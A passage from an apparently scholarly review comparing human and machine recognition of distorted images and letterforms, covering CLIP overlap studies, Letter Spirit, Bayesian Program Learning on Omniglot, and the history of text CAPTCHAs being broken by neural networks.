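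Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers, though the transformers were typically more accurate on clear images. Under severe distortion, the transformers' errors were more human-like, and those of convolutional networks had almost nothing in common with people's. Averaging over all distortion strengths would hide this reversal. Networks trained on images paired with text resembled people most consistently across both groups, but no network came close to the level of agreement between people. The networks trained with text were versions of CLIP and a similar system, BLIP. Both are several years old, so the result may not hold for newer models. Only four people saw each condition, so the human baseline is also rather rough.

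Error consistency records whether an answer is wrong but not which wrong answer it is. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) used the 2018 data to study the direction of mistakes. If an observer labels 10% of cat images as dogs but only 4% of dog images as cats, the pair has an asymmetry of 0.06. The 16 categories make 120 pairs. People showed some asymmetry in 71% of them and networks in 54%, but among the asymmetrical pairs the average asymmetry was 0.042 for people and 0.141 for networks. The networks' one-way errors were therefore stronger and concentrated in a few categories, as ResNet-152's were in bottles.

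Training on distorted images reduced the networks' average asymmetry to the human level or below it. Their errors were still less widely spread than people's, with only 50 to 58% of pairs asymmetrical. Some of the human spread may be chance, because the analysis counted a pair as asymmetrical if there was any difference, which a single stray answer can produce.

People and networks can also differ in how their accuracy declines as an image gets worse. In *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) used each system's confusions to estimate how much information about an image it must keep to hold its errors to a given level. CLIP was about as accurate as people overall, but its estimated trade-off between information and error was steeper and more abrupt, so it would tend to lose the distinctions between categories more suddenly than people do. Vision transformers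 could not be distinguished from people in how abrupt their trade-off was. The trade-off curves are inferred by modelling each system as a noisy channel, so they are less direct evidence than a count of errors.

### Recognising objects from fragments

In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested one ability, contour integration, rather than distorting the whole image with noise or blur. Contour integration joins separate pieces of an outline into a single form. The researchers replaced the outlines of everyday objects with dots or short strokes, and varied the number of these fragments from 12% to 100% of the most that would fit without overlapping. The fragments stayed in their original places, unlike the pieces of a letter in Shatter. Fifty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 12 categories, so guessing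 would score 8.3%. They reached 50% accuracy with only 35% of the fragments.

The researchers tested 1,038 networks. They used a network's own answers if it had suitable output categories. They also fitted a simple new output stage to every network, using 120 labelled examples at each level of fragmentation. With all the fragments shown, the study's fitted curves put accuracy at about 83% for people, 44% for networks with the new output stage and 15% for networks without it. With 12% of the fragments shown, accuracy was about 21% for people and 25% for networks with the new output stage. People therefore had no advantage when there were few fragments to join, but their accuracy rose far more with each added fragment.

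Lonnqvist and colleagues say the networks perform barely above chance when shown 35% of the fragments, even with the new output stage. That seems too harsh, because their own curve shows about 35% accuracy at that point, roughly four times chance.

Differences in accuracy between networks depended mostly on the amount of training data. Training set size had a correlation of 0.814 with accuracy, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation, while computation per image had a correlation of 0.334. The type of design mattered less than either. GPT-4o, a general model OpenAI released in 2024, came close to human accuracy without any fitting.

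People did better with strokes than with dots, presumably because a stroke shows which way the outline runs. The networks did too, and the difference was greater in those with larger training sets. Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that a network can learn contour integration from enough data and does not need it built in. The evidence for this is mostly correlational, since large training sets differ from small ones in content as well as size.

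In a direct experiment, they also added fragmented pictures to the training data of small networks. These networks became better at recognising fragments and acquired a stronger shape bias than the network trained on repainted images, but became slightly worse at recognising full-colour pictures.

### Whether the images were new to the networks

Larger training sets may produce better scores because they already contain images like those in the test. Lonnqvist and colleagues guarded against direct copies by making their own pictures and keeping them unpublished until they had tested the models, though they could not rule out similar pictures in the training data. Most other tests offer less protection. Sketches are new to a network trained only on ImageNet photographs, but probably not to one trained on images from the web, which has sketches of nearly everything. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues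 acknowledged that the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar images is unclear for CLIP, although they thought it unlikely that CLIP's training data included many of their exact distortions.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, measured how much test images overlapped with LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images that others had used to train an open version of CLIP. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a standard test set of sketches, had near duplicates in LAION-400M, while only 0.04% had them in ImageNet's own training photographs. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M recognised up to 69% of the sketches that had duplicates in the collection, but only 35% of those without a similar counterpart.

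The researchers then removed the images that resembled the test pictures and retrained CLIP from scratch. They started with 201 million images, including all of ImageNet, and tested on sketches and on ImageNet-R, a collection of other renditions such as paintings and cartoons. They used an existing CLIP network to measure the similarity between pictures on a scale from −1 to 1. For each test picture, they found the most similar photograph in ImageNet and used its similarity as a limit. If the limit for a sketch of a dog was 0.6, they deleted every web image whose similarity to that sketch was above 0.6. The remaining data were therefore no closer to the test pictures than ImageNet is.

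| Images removed before training | Number removed | Accuracy on sketches | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.21% | 72.90% |
| Similar to the sketch test | 8.3 million | 44.78% | 69.35% |
| Similar to the rendition test | 5.7 million | 46.92% | 69.48% |
| Similar to any of six tests | 12.4 million | 44.12% | 67.88% |

A network trained only on ImageNet, and as accurate as CLIP on ordinary photographs, would be expected to recognise about 14% of the sketches. The full CLIP scored about 36 percentage points higher. Removing training images similar to those in the sketch test cut this lead by 5.4 points, or 15%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that close similarity between training and test images cannot explain most of CLIP's performance. On this reading, training on a large and varied collection teaches a network something general about objects, which it can still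 apply when the closest matches are removed from the collection.

But CLIP had still seen sketches after the removal. When the test picture was a sketch of a dog, the training data still contained sketches of cats, horses and cars, and any sketch of a dog that fell below the limit. CLIP may be robust because its data still included the style of the test pictures and, separately, the objects in them. Another experiment in the same study fits this explanation. When the researchers discarded the half of their web images that were least like a test, accuracy on that test did not fall, but discarding the most similar images lowered it sharply. If variety alone made CLIP robust, losing 100 million dissimilar images should have lowered accuracy somewhat.

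Even if coverage is the explanation, CLIP would still have to combine a style learned from some objects with an object learned in other styles. Wang and colleagues tested this ability with Chinese characters. When few extra fonts were available, programs that used components did far better than programs that treated each character as a whole, so the ability can depend heavily on how a system represents its input.

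Removing every sketch, painting and cartoon from the training data would distinguish between the two explanations. If accuracy on sketches then fell to about 14%, coverage would explain CLIP's advantage. If it stayed near 45%, the robustness would not depend on having trained on those styles. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not attempt this in 2023 because it requires a nearly perfect way of identifying sketches. They mention tattoos and small drawings on objects in photographs as doubtful cases.

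Testers can also make new kinds of image instead of removing old ones from the training data. *LAION-C* (2025) is a set of distorted images designed for this purpose. Its human baseline comes from 19 students, who had 2.5 seconds to view each image, compared with 0.2 or 0.3 seconds in the earlier studies. A model that is robust because its training data included similar distortions should do badly on a truly new one, much as the 2018 networks did on the noise left out of their training. The test will become somewhat less useful over time, because published images can end up in later training data.

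## Programs built on a theory of what letters are

The networks in the comparisons with people learned about shape only from images. Three groups of researchers instead wrote a theory of letters, or of shapes in general, into a program before giving it any examples. If such a program can read unfamiliar letterforms, the theory is enough to produce that much flexibility.

### Letters on a grid of 21 points

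Letter Spirit, the letter-designing program that Hofstadter planned with Gary McGraw at Indiana University, works with lower-case letters on a grid of 21 points, three across and seven down. Each letter consists of short straight segments that join neighbouring points. The grid has room for 14 horizontal, 18 vertical and 24 diagonal segments, 56 in all. Each segment is either on or off, which allows 2⁵⁶ patterns, or about 7 × 10¹⁶. According to Hofstadter and McGraw, people had designed about 600 complete alphabets, which the project calls gridfonts, on this grid by 1993.

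The designs vary so much partly because the grid rules out small changes. McGraw and Hofstadter's *Perception and Creation of Diverse Alphabetic Styles* gives an example in which removing one segment from a clear e leaves a z, and adding one segment elsewhere turns the z into an a. A program that counted shared segments would rate the e and the z as almost identical.

Before Letter Spirit can extend a style, it has to recognise the letters it starts from. *Emergent Letter Perception* (McGraw and Hofstadter, 1996) describes a recogniser based on roles, the conceptual parts that Hofstadter had proposed in 1982. Its input is the list of segments that are on. It runs many small routines, choosing the next one by weighted lottery. It first divides the shape into parts and labels them, without referring to any letter. Some routines put "glue" on the joints between segments, usually more where two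 segments form a straight line than where they meet at an angle. The program then breaks the shape at its weak joints, usually into parts of two to four segments. Other routines give each part labels such as "tall", "straight" or "left side", and score how well each label fits.

The labels then activate roles. For example, a part labelled tall, straight, thin and on the left activates the left-post role, which b, h and k share. Roles compete for parts, and the program may move a segment between neighbouring parts so that one fits a role better. If a part fits no role, the program dissolves it and regroups its segments. The roles therefore affect how the program divides the shape, whereas in Pandemonium, the early feature detector, results passed only from the detectors up to the letters.

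Filled roles activate whole letters. A b, for instance, can be a post joined in two places to an open bowl, or a post joined in one place to a closed loop. The program also checks how the roles relate, because a good post beside a good loop may look more like an l followed by an o. If one letter is clearly ahead, the program chooses it, but if several are close, it rejects the shape as ambiguous. It outputs the letter, its parts, and notes on how each part departs from the norm, such as a crossbar that is too short or too high. These notes serve much the same purpose as the quirk-notes in Hofstadter's 1982 paper.

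### Human readers on the same grid

McGraw, Rehling and Goldstone (1994), in *Letter Perception*, showed grid letters one at a time to 35 people from the university. Each letter was drawn in thicker lines on a faint picture of the whole grid, and people pressed the key for the letter they thought it was. No alphabet appeared on the screen, so they could not succeed by matching shapes, as the observers in Pelli's noise experiments could.

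The set had 389 normal letters and six complete gridfonts, which ranged from fairly plain to eccentric. Over 17,983 trials, people were right 84.0% of the time. They scored 90.1% on the normal letters, taking 1.46 seconds on average, and 68.7% on the gridfonts, taking 2.80 seconds. Their scores on individual gridfonts ranged from 85.3% on Hint Four to 52.1% on Bowtie. Fluent readers therefore misidentified nearly a third of the gridfont letters, even though the images were clean and there was no fixed time limit. The usual claim that people read new fonts without effort doesn't hold for single letters in styles this extreme.

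McGraw and colleagues predicted that people would confuse letters with similar roles, such as n and r, rather than letters that merely overlap in shape. To measure overlap, they averaged the versions of each letter into a list of 56 numbers and calculated the distances between the lists. By this measure e is very close to s, and c to o, yet people confused e and s only 0.20% of the time and c and o only 0.65%. They confused u and v 16.30% of the time, and n and r 4.05%, although neither pair stood out as close by the same measure.

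These errors are weaker evidence for roles than they may seem. Many individual u's and v's could nearly coincide even if the average u and v do not. The theory can also explain awkward cases after the fact. A b and an h have similar roles, but people confused them only 1.30% of the time. McGraw and colleagues explain that readers know the two letters are close, so they pay special attention to whether the shape is closed at the bottom.

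McGraw and Hofstadter summarise a separate experiment in which people preferred to divide letters in ways that matched the letters' roles, rather than in ways favoured by general rules of visual grouping. The preference disappeared when the experimenters flipped or inverted the letterforms so that they were no longer letters. The geometry was the same in both cases, so the preference must have come from what people knew about letters.

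### How well the recogniser did

In the 1996 comparison, which gives every letter of the alphabet equal weight, people scored 85.0% on the normal letters and 65.4% on the stylised ones, which were the kind the theory was meant to explain. The program did better than people on the normal letters, at 93.8%, but much worse on the stylised ones, at 51.4%. Its score fell by 42 percentage points between the two sets, compared with 20 for people.

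The program's answers resembled human ones. On the stylised letters, its pattern of responses correlated with people's at 0.73. Part of that correlation comes from letters that both got right, because the calculation covers all 26 possible answers to each letter, including the correct one.

Rehling (2001) rebuilt the recogniser in *Letter Spirit (part two)*. His version first guesses the letter from its overall shape, checking how far the shape overlaps with a typical example of each letter, where its loose ends are, whether it is closed, and whether it rises above or falls below the body of the line. It then divides the segments into parts to suit the best guess and tests whether those parts fill the right roles. If they don't, it divides the segments another way.

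The standard for filling a role starts high and falls by 10% after every 800 steps. The program needed only 35 steps for a clear b but almost 3,400 for one peculiar a, and it regrouped the segments of that a 23 times in the first 800. It found the right division early, but the upper part was too unlike the arch of a normal a to qualify until the standard had fallen four times, to about 66% of its original value. Starting with a low standard would save time on such letters, but then almost any part could fill any role, and almost any shape could pass for almost any letter. Hofstadter described this conflict between completeness and consistency for an A-drawing machine, and Rehling had to settle it by adjusting numbers.

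His comparison gives the following percentages of correct answers. The harder subset leaves out some of the easiest letters, which he used to train the neural network and other learning programs.

| Recogniser | Normal letters | All 545 letters | Harder subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehling's version | 98.5 | 93.5 | 91.6 |
| McGraw's version of 1995 | 95.5 | 82.4 | – |
| Small neural network | – | – | 79.2 |
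| Guess from overall shape alone | – | – | 65.6 |
| People | 90.1 | 84.0 | 80.1 |

Rehling's version made fewer than half as many errors as people. He notes that the people were not experts in reading difficult typefaces, and that his changes made the program's errors somewhat less like theirs. He also chose the starting standard, the rate at which it fell and the length of each stage to maximise overall performance. If he judged performance on these same letters, the scores are somewhat too favourable to the program.

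The three-layer network had no roles and learned only from examples, yet it scored within a percentage point of people. So on this grid, a program doesn't need a theory of roles to match the average human score. The theory may account for the further gain to 91.6%, though Rehling's version also guessed from a letter's overall shape and had been adjusted for years.

Rehling's version scored lower on a wider test of 23 complete gridfonts, where it was right 79.0% of the time over ten attempts at each letter. It scored 100% on Standard Square, 60.4% on Bowtie, 13.5% on Sluice and zero on Three-D. Some of the gridfonts were included to expose its weaknesses, and there are no human scores for the whole set, so the 79.0% is of little use for comparing the program with people.

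Some of the failures came from the way the program searched. It read the b of a gridfont called Slant as a d, although Rehling says that people would see the shape only as a b. The initial guess favoured d, the resulting parts were barely acceptable, and the program stopped at the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. A longer search could correct this.

Other failures came from the theory as Rehling had implemented it. The program requires every part to be continuous and allows no segment to belong to two parts. In Sluice, many parts have gaps. In the x of Flournoy Ranch, the two strokes share a segment, so the program cannot read it as an x however long it searches. The t of Weird Arrow has an empty space that a reader has to see as the crossbar. Hofstadter's case against fixed questionnaires had included letters in which one stroke serves as two, but his own group's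 program, despite its flexible roles, still had fixed rules about what could count as a part.

### What the grid leaves out

A person reading print has to find the strokes before deciding what they are for. The grid supplies the strokes in advance as 56 yes-or-no values, so the recogniser never has to determine whether a faint mark is a stroke or a speck, where a thick curve begins to bend, or whether two lines touch. Light printing hid the thin stroke of an n from Thaller's reading machine, but on the grid that stroke would be either present or absent. A decorative A with strokes made of leaves could not enter the program until someone had traced it as a few straight lines, and the tracing would solve most of the visual problem.

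In *Perception and Creation of Diverse Alphabetic Styles*, McGraw and Hofstadter anticipate the objection that letters on a grid are a "toy domain". They reply that the simplification magnifies the conceptual problems, since a designer who cannot adjust a curve has to change what makes the letter an e or an a. They also claim that the grid removes only the need for expertise, which is too strong, because they say in the same article that they adopted it to avoid modelling low-level vision. The human data support the rest of their reply. People could see every segment in Bowtie clearly but still got nearly half its letters wrong, so identifying a letter remains difficult after the strokes have been found.

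Letter Spirit lets roles influence how segments form parts. A fuller version might also let roles influence which dark marks in a real image count as strokes, but the gridfont results don't test this because the letters are drawn on a grid.

The researchers also wrote the roles, their norms and their relations by hand. The recogniser can stretch the roles for the letter "a" to fit an unusual "a", but someone has to write new roles before it can recognise a character from a foreign alphabet.

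### Characters as instructions for a pen

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) presents Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), a method that creates a description of a new character from one image. BPL assumes that somebody drew the character with a pen, works out a likely way of drawing it, and uses that procedure to recognise further examples.

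To train and test BPL, they assembled Omniglot, the collection of handwritten characters that Zhang and colleagues later used as extra fonts. It contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets and records the pen movements as well as the finished images. BPL learned general facts about drawing from 30 of the alphabets. The tests used characters from other alphabets and supplied only images.

BPL represents a character as a small program with three kinds of component: strokes, the simpler movements within them, and relations between strokes. A stroke begins when the pen touches the page and ends when it lifts. Brief pauses divide a stroke into simpler movements, which BPL takes from a library it has learned from the 30 alphabets. Relations specify whether each new stroke begins at the start of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or independently. For example, a plus sign could be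 a vertical stroke followed by a horizontal one that starts independently, while a T could be a horizontal stroke followed by a second stroke that starts partway along it.

BPL also has to allow for the fact that nobody draws a character the same way twice. It therefore distinguishes the general program, ψ, from a particular drawing, θ, which includes small errors in the movements, a starting position and an overall tilt or stretch. The image, I, is the ink that results. The probability of one program, drawing and image together is

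P(ψ) × P(θ | ψ) × P(I | θ)

P(ψ) is high when the program ψ describes a character with a typical number of strokes and common movements. P(θ | ψ) is high when the drawing θ follows the program closely, and P(I | θ) is high when the ink in the image I lies where the drawing would put it.

When BPL is given a new character, it must search for the program using only the image. It cannot try every combination of strokes, so a fast procedure proposes ways of drawing the image, and a slower one adjusts the best of them to increase the probability described above. BPL keeps several of the resulting programs because different strokes can leave the same marks, just as a printed x may be two slashes or two crescents.

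### Scoring a second image

To decide whether another image shows the same character, BPL refits each program to it. The strokes and their relations stay the same, but the pen movements can vary within the limits that BPL has learned from people's drawings. The score is the logarithm of the probability of the second image given the first, log P(I₂ | I₁). In simplified form,

P(I₂ | I₁) ≈ w₁ P(I₂ | ψ₁) + w₂ P(I₂ | ψ₂) + …

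where the weights w reflect how well each program explained the first image and add up to 1.

Suppose BPL has two programs for a new character, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The first gives a candidate image a probability of 10⁻³⁵⁰, and the second gives it 10⁻³⁰⁰. The weighted sum is almost exactly 0.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁰, so one program that fits both images is enough for a good score, even if its weight is small. If every program gives a rival image less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, the rival scores far lower and BPL rejects it. The probabilities are tiny because each image has thousands of points, and only their relative size matters. In one example from Lake and colleagues, the correct image scored −646 and two wrong ones scored −1,276 and −1,794.

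Checking whether the same strokes could produce two images differs from comparing the images directly. Another person's version of a character may slant, wobble and share few dark points with the original, but the same strokes in the same relation can still produce it. A different character may overlap more with the original but need a stroke that starts in the wrong place.

### One-shot results

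In each trial, people or programs saw one image of a new character and had to find the same character among 20 that somebody else had drawn from the same alphabet. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. A program that measured the distance between inked shapes was wrong 38.8% of the time. The error rate was 13.5% for a convolutional network and 8.0% for a Siamese network, which learns to judge whether two images show the same thing. It was 4.5% for people and 3.3% for BPL.

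BPL's small lead over people is not meaningful, because the participants answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy. Its lead over the networks is much larger, but BPL learned from recordings of pen movements, while the networks learned only from images. Some of that lead may therefore be due to the extra information rather than a better theory.

Lake and colleagues also examined the theory more directly by removing parts of BPL and repeating the test. The error rate rose to 14.0% when they allowed only one stroke per character, and to 11.0% when they kept the strokes but removed what BPL had learned about how much drawings of the same character vary from person to person. Both versions did worse than the Siamese network. BPL evidently needs separate strokes and realistic limits on their variation.

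With five background alphabets instead of 30, BPL had error rates of 4.3% for one selection and 4.0% for another. The convolutional network's error rates rose to 24.0% and 22.3%. BPL has less to learn because its design already represents characters as strokes related in certain ways.

The same programs can draw characters as well as recognise them, which a network that only assigns labels cannot do. Judges who had to tell BPL's new drawings of a character from people's were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. They were right 65% of the time for a version of BPL restricted to one stroke.

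Omniglot differs from a collection of fonts in ways that favour BPL. People copying a foreign character on a screen mostly reproduce its strokes, so two versions differ more in slant and steadiness than in structure. Type designers deliberately change the structure. If BPL had seen only one example of an a, without a hook over its bowl, it would have no basis for classifying a hooked a as the same letter, because the two need different strokes. Readers recognise both because they have long experience with the letter. The theory that letters are made of pen strokes also fits thin lines better than slab serifs, outlined letters or Shatter, whose visible edges don't match the movements of a pen. BPL shows how a learner can form a new category quickly, but Omniglot doesn't test how far that category extends across styles.

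### How later tests became easier

*The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019), a review of progress to 2018, found that many researchers had adopted the one-shot task but changed it. In a popular version, the alternatives came from different alphabets. This is usually easier, because letters in one alphabet tend to share a style and differ in small details, while a Hebrew letter and a Korean one may look different at a glance. Researchers also used 40 background alphabets instead of 30, and rotated every character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees to create new ones, which quadrupled the number of training characters.

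The review gives these error rates, in per cent. The first column is the average of two tests with different sets of five alphabets.

| Method | 5 alphabets, same-alphabet test | 30 alphabets, same-alphabet test | 30 plus rotations, same-alphabet test | 40 plus rotations, mixed-alphabet test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 4.5 | – | – |
| BPL | 4.2 | 3.3 | – | – |
| Simple convolutional network | 23.2 | 13.5 | – | – |
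| Prototypical network | 30.1 | 13.7 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | – | – | 1.5 | 2.5 |

A prototypical network is trained on thousands of small one-shot problems and learns to represent images of the same character with similar lists of numbers. Its published error rate of 4.0% looked almost as good as BPL's. When Lake and colleagues retrained it for the original task, its error rate was 13.7%, no better than the simple network's in 2015. Adding the rotated characters to the training data lowered the rate to 6.0%, so the extra data removed more than half of the errors. Lake and colleagues also report a system with an error rate of 4.8% on mixed alphabets and 18.7% on the original task, though part of that difference is due to the original task's smaller training set.

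The attentive recurrent comparator is a stronger challenge to BPL. It looks back and forth between two images, comparing a region of one with a region of the other, and learns where to look. It has no built-in representation of strokes. On the harder test, where the alternatives come from one alphabet, its error rate was 1.5%, lower than that of people or BPL. Its training images included rotated characters and were randomly stretched, slanted and shifted.

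Lake and colleagues consider the extra characters an unfair advantage, since most people learn to read only one or a few alphabets, so they recommend the five-alphabet test as the closest to human experience. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the networks, because a child has spent years looking at objects, and often drawing them, before learning any alphabet, while a network trained only on Omniglot has done neither. Lake and colleagues partly concede this when they accept that random distortion of the training images may stand in for abilities of the human visual system, but they are less willing to accept extra characters. How much training counts as human-like therefore depends on what a person has already learned or can do before learning to read, which the error rates don't measure.

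They also object that classification was only one of the five tasks in the original Omniglot challenge. The others included working out the strokes in an image, drawing new versions of a character and inventing characters that fit an alphabet. BPL attempted all five with one model, and no later system had done so by the time of the review.

### Contours, surfaces and overlapping letters

BPL's theory of pen strokes suits dark lines on a blank page. In 2017 Dileep George and colleagues at the company Vicarious published the Recursive Cortical Network (RCN), which starts from a more general theory of visible shapes. It describes an object's contour separately from the surface inside it. Colour and pattern belong to the surface, so the description of an A's contour can stay the same whether the letter is black, striped or covered with flowers.

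The contour description has several levels. Short edges combine into corners and curves, and these combine into letters. At each level, a piece can move slightly from its usual position, which allows the letter to bend or stretch. RCN links neighbouring pieces, so that the position of one limits where the next can be. This constraint keeps the contour connected. Without it, the model would also accept broken strokes. A cut-up letter from Shatter would violate the constraint at every cut.

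RCN first works upwards from the edges in an image to a list of possible letters, then back down from each candidate to the edges that letter would account for. This helps when letters touch or overlap. In a crowded word, an r and an n may together contain a plausible m, so all three letters become candidates. The program looks for the combination that best explains the whole image without using the same edge twice. If the m leaves part of the n unexplained, the program chooses the r and n. A program that had to separate the letters before recognising them would often need luck to cut in the right place.

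An ordinary convolutional network has no explicit rule that contours stay connected or that one letter can hide part of another. It has to learn the effects of bending, crowding and overlap from examples, so it needs many more. Lake and colleagues' review compares RCN with such networks on equal terms. Trained on the original 30 Omniglot alphabets, RCN made 7.3% errors in the same-alphabet test, about half as many as the simple convolutional network or the prototypical network. BPL made fewer errors than RCN, though it had the pen recordings. George and colleagues also reported that RCN could read several kinds of distorted-text challenge after training on far fewer examples than earlier networks needed.

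Given one image of a new character, RCN draws reasonable new versions, but Lake and colleagues found that these versions vary less than the ones people draw. If the model allows too little variation, it may also reject unusual letterforms that people would accept.

### Whether the built-in structure is necessary

Letter Spirit, BPL and RCN each show that a particular theory of letters can support flexible recognition within a certain range of shapes. The three theories cannot all be necessary for reading, because they divide letters differently. Letter Spirit divides a printed b into conceptual roles, a post and a bowl, while BPL divides it into a sequence of pen movements and RCN into linked pieces of contour. Each program worked reasonably well on its own material, so good performance alone cannot show which of these theories people use, if any.

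The tests in which Lake and colleagues removed parts of BPL show that BPL needs strokes, but not that every system does. The attentive recurrent comparator reached a low error rate without them. Similarly, the small network that almost matched people on the grid letters did so without roles.

Larger networks have since gained abilities that once seemed to need special design. Lonnqvist and colleagues found that networks trained on more data were better at joining fragments of an outline, the task that RCN's links between neighbouring pieces were designed for. The Rosetta network of Simon and colleagues learned to match unfamiliar symbols without being given any description of strokes or roles. Such networks may form something like strokes or contours internally. If they do, the structure would still matter, but nobody would have to build it in. A researcher would need to examine or disrupt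 the network's internal units to find out, because this can't be determined from error rates.

The best remaining argument for built-in structure is that a good theory of letters helps a lot when training examples are scarce, though very little once there are enough of them. With five background alphabets, BPL made about a seventh as many errors as the prototypical network. In the Chinese character tests of Wang and colleagues, the component-based programs were also far ahead when there was one extra font, but barely ahead when there were 22.

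## Distorted-text challenges on the web as a field test

Tests such as Omniglot stay fixed after publication, but designers of distorted-text challenges on the web kept changing their lettering for more than a decade to stop programs from reading it. These challenges are a type of CAPTCHA (short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart"), an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. A visitor must type a distorted word or string correctly to continue. Spammers who wanted thousands of free email accounts had a reason to write programs that could read the strings, and designers had a reason to change the lettering whenever those programs succeeded. This amounted to a long, unplanned experiment on what programs could read.

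### The wager behind the CAPTCHA

In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues set out the reasoning behind such tests. They credit the first practical system to the search engine AltaVista, which used slightly distorted characters to stop programs from registering web pages. The system was meant only to defeat standard character-recognition software. In 2001 Coates, Baird and Fateman had proposed a similar test, Pessimal Print, which used print with the kind of damage that had caused problems for Thaller's reading machine.

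Von Ahn and colleagues concede that nobody can prove a program unable to pass a test that people pass, because on a mechanistic view the human brain is such a program. They therefore borrow a method from cryptography, where the security of some codes rests on the assumption that nobody can factor very large numbers quickly. The security of a CAPTCHA likewise rests on the assumption that nobody can yet solve some problem in artificial intelligence. Their definition requires that at least a share α of people pass the test with a probability above β. It also requires that anyone who has a program that passes with a probability above η be able to turn it into a solution to a hard AI problem. A problem counts as hard if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that a solution would be difficult to find.

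The researchers expected to benefit whether or not programs learned to pass the test. Websites can use it to tell people from programs until someone writes a program that passes, which would mean solving an AI problem, preferably a useful one. For this to work, the designer has to publish the test's code and keep only its random choices secret. A test that relied on a secret collection of odd fonts would not qualify, because anyone who got the collection could write a program that passes without advancing AI.

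The test doesn't need a large gap between the pass rates of people and programs, since a website can repeat it. If people pass 90% of the time and programs 10%, the site can pose three challenges and require two correct answers. People then pass 97.2% of the time and programs 2.8%.

The AI problem behind a text CAPTCHA is narrower than reading in general. A program takes an image of a word in one of a known set of fonts and applies a distortion chosen at random from another known set, and the solver has to recover the word. A solver could do this perfectly and still fail on a font or distortion outside those sets, so breaking a text CAPTCHA does not prove that a machine can read unfamiliar lettering.

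### Single characters and joined characters

In 2004, Chellapilla and Simard at Microsoft studied commercial CAPTCHAs, also called human interaction proofs, hoping to learn where machine learning fell short of people. *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* reported that most of the challenges tested only recognition, meaning that a program could find each character with little trouble and only had to name it. Machine learning could handle these challenges easily.

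Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005), in *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*, then compared people with a convolutional network. They showed 44 employees of a large software company single characters in separate boxes and asked them to type what they saw, with no time limit. The characters were capitals and digits in Times New Roman, excluding the five easiest to confuse, such as O and 0. Each of seven experiments varied one kind of distortion or clutter, from very mild to far worse than any website would use.

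The network matched or beat people in all seven comparisons. When the distortion rippled a letter's strokes, people read well up to a strength of 40 and poorly from 60, but the network's accuracy stayed above 99.5% at 60 and above 96% at 80. Thin lines drawn across the letters also hurt people much more than the network. Thin lines in the background colour, which cut a letter into pieces, hardly affected either. Thick lines in the letter's own colour were the hardest for both because they hid much of its shape.

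The network had an advantage over the people because, in each experiment, it trained on 90,000 characters with the same kind of distortion (about 2,900 examples of each), while the people had no practice. Geirhos and colleagues later got the same result with photographs, where networks easily beat people on a distortion the networks had trained on. Because the experiments used only one font, they also could not test whether the network would recognise an A of a new design. They do establish that many of the images people misread still held enough information to identify the letter. This fits the finding of Pelli and colleagues that people need about ten times as much energy as an ideal observer.

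Programs still struggled with segmentation, which means finding where each character is and in what order they come. A program that correctly named 98% of separate characters would read about 89% of six-character strings without error if it knew where the characters were. If it could separate the characters in only one string out of ten, its success would fall to about 9%. Chellapilla and colleagues concluded that a CAPTCHA's strength depended almost entirely on segmentation, and advised designers to make it harder.

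A program may fail on unusual lettering because letters touch, such as an r and an n, even if it can read each one correctly in isolation. Chellapilla and colleagues note that people very likely separate and recognise characters at the same time, as the Recursive Cortical Network was later designed to do. A tester can find the cause of a failure by showing the program the same letterforms both apart and joined.

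### The retirement of distorted text

By the end of the decade, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were squeezing characters together until they touched and setting them along a wave, as seen in the challenges collected for *How Good are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* (Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues, 2010). Another service, reCAPTCHA, used words from scanned books that recognition software had failed to read, so each visitor's answer also helped to digitise a book (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, *reCAPTCHA*).

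These harder designs held up for a time. The Register's *Popular CAPTCHAs easily defeated* (2011) reports that a program from Stanford University passed Visa's challenge 66% of the time and eBay's 43% of the time. Only Google's and reCAPTCHA's challenges consistently kept it out.

Google, which by then owned reCAPTCHA, ended that resistance. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network on millions of images from the hardest category of reCAPTCHA text. It transcribed 99.8% of 100,000 test images correctly, with capitals and small letters counted as different. A single network found, separated and identified the characters jointly, so a larger network and more data overcame the segmentation problem that had protected CAPTCHAs in 2005.

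Similar networks did worse on ordinary photographs than on CAPTCHAs, which are distorted on purpose. On Google's pictures of house numbers, a network got only 91% completely right, though it had tens of millions of examples and mostly needed to read digits. Part of the gap arose because some of the labels were wrong and the network had to find the number within a larger picture. A plausible reason for the rest is that the CAPTCHAs all came from one generator, while the house numbers came from more than 12 countries.

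In December 2014, Google announced in *Are you a robot?* (Shet, 2014) that distorted text alone was "no longer a dependable test". Its replacement asked most visitors to tick a box while software analysed their behaviour before, during and after the click. If the analysis was inconclusive, the visitor got a further challenge, such as selecting every picture of a cat. For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) inspected 200 of the most popular websites and found distorted text on 14 and reCAPTCHA on 68.

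### How well people did

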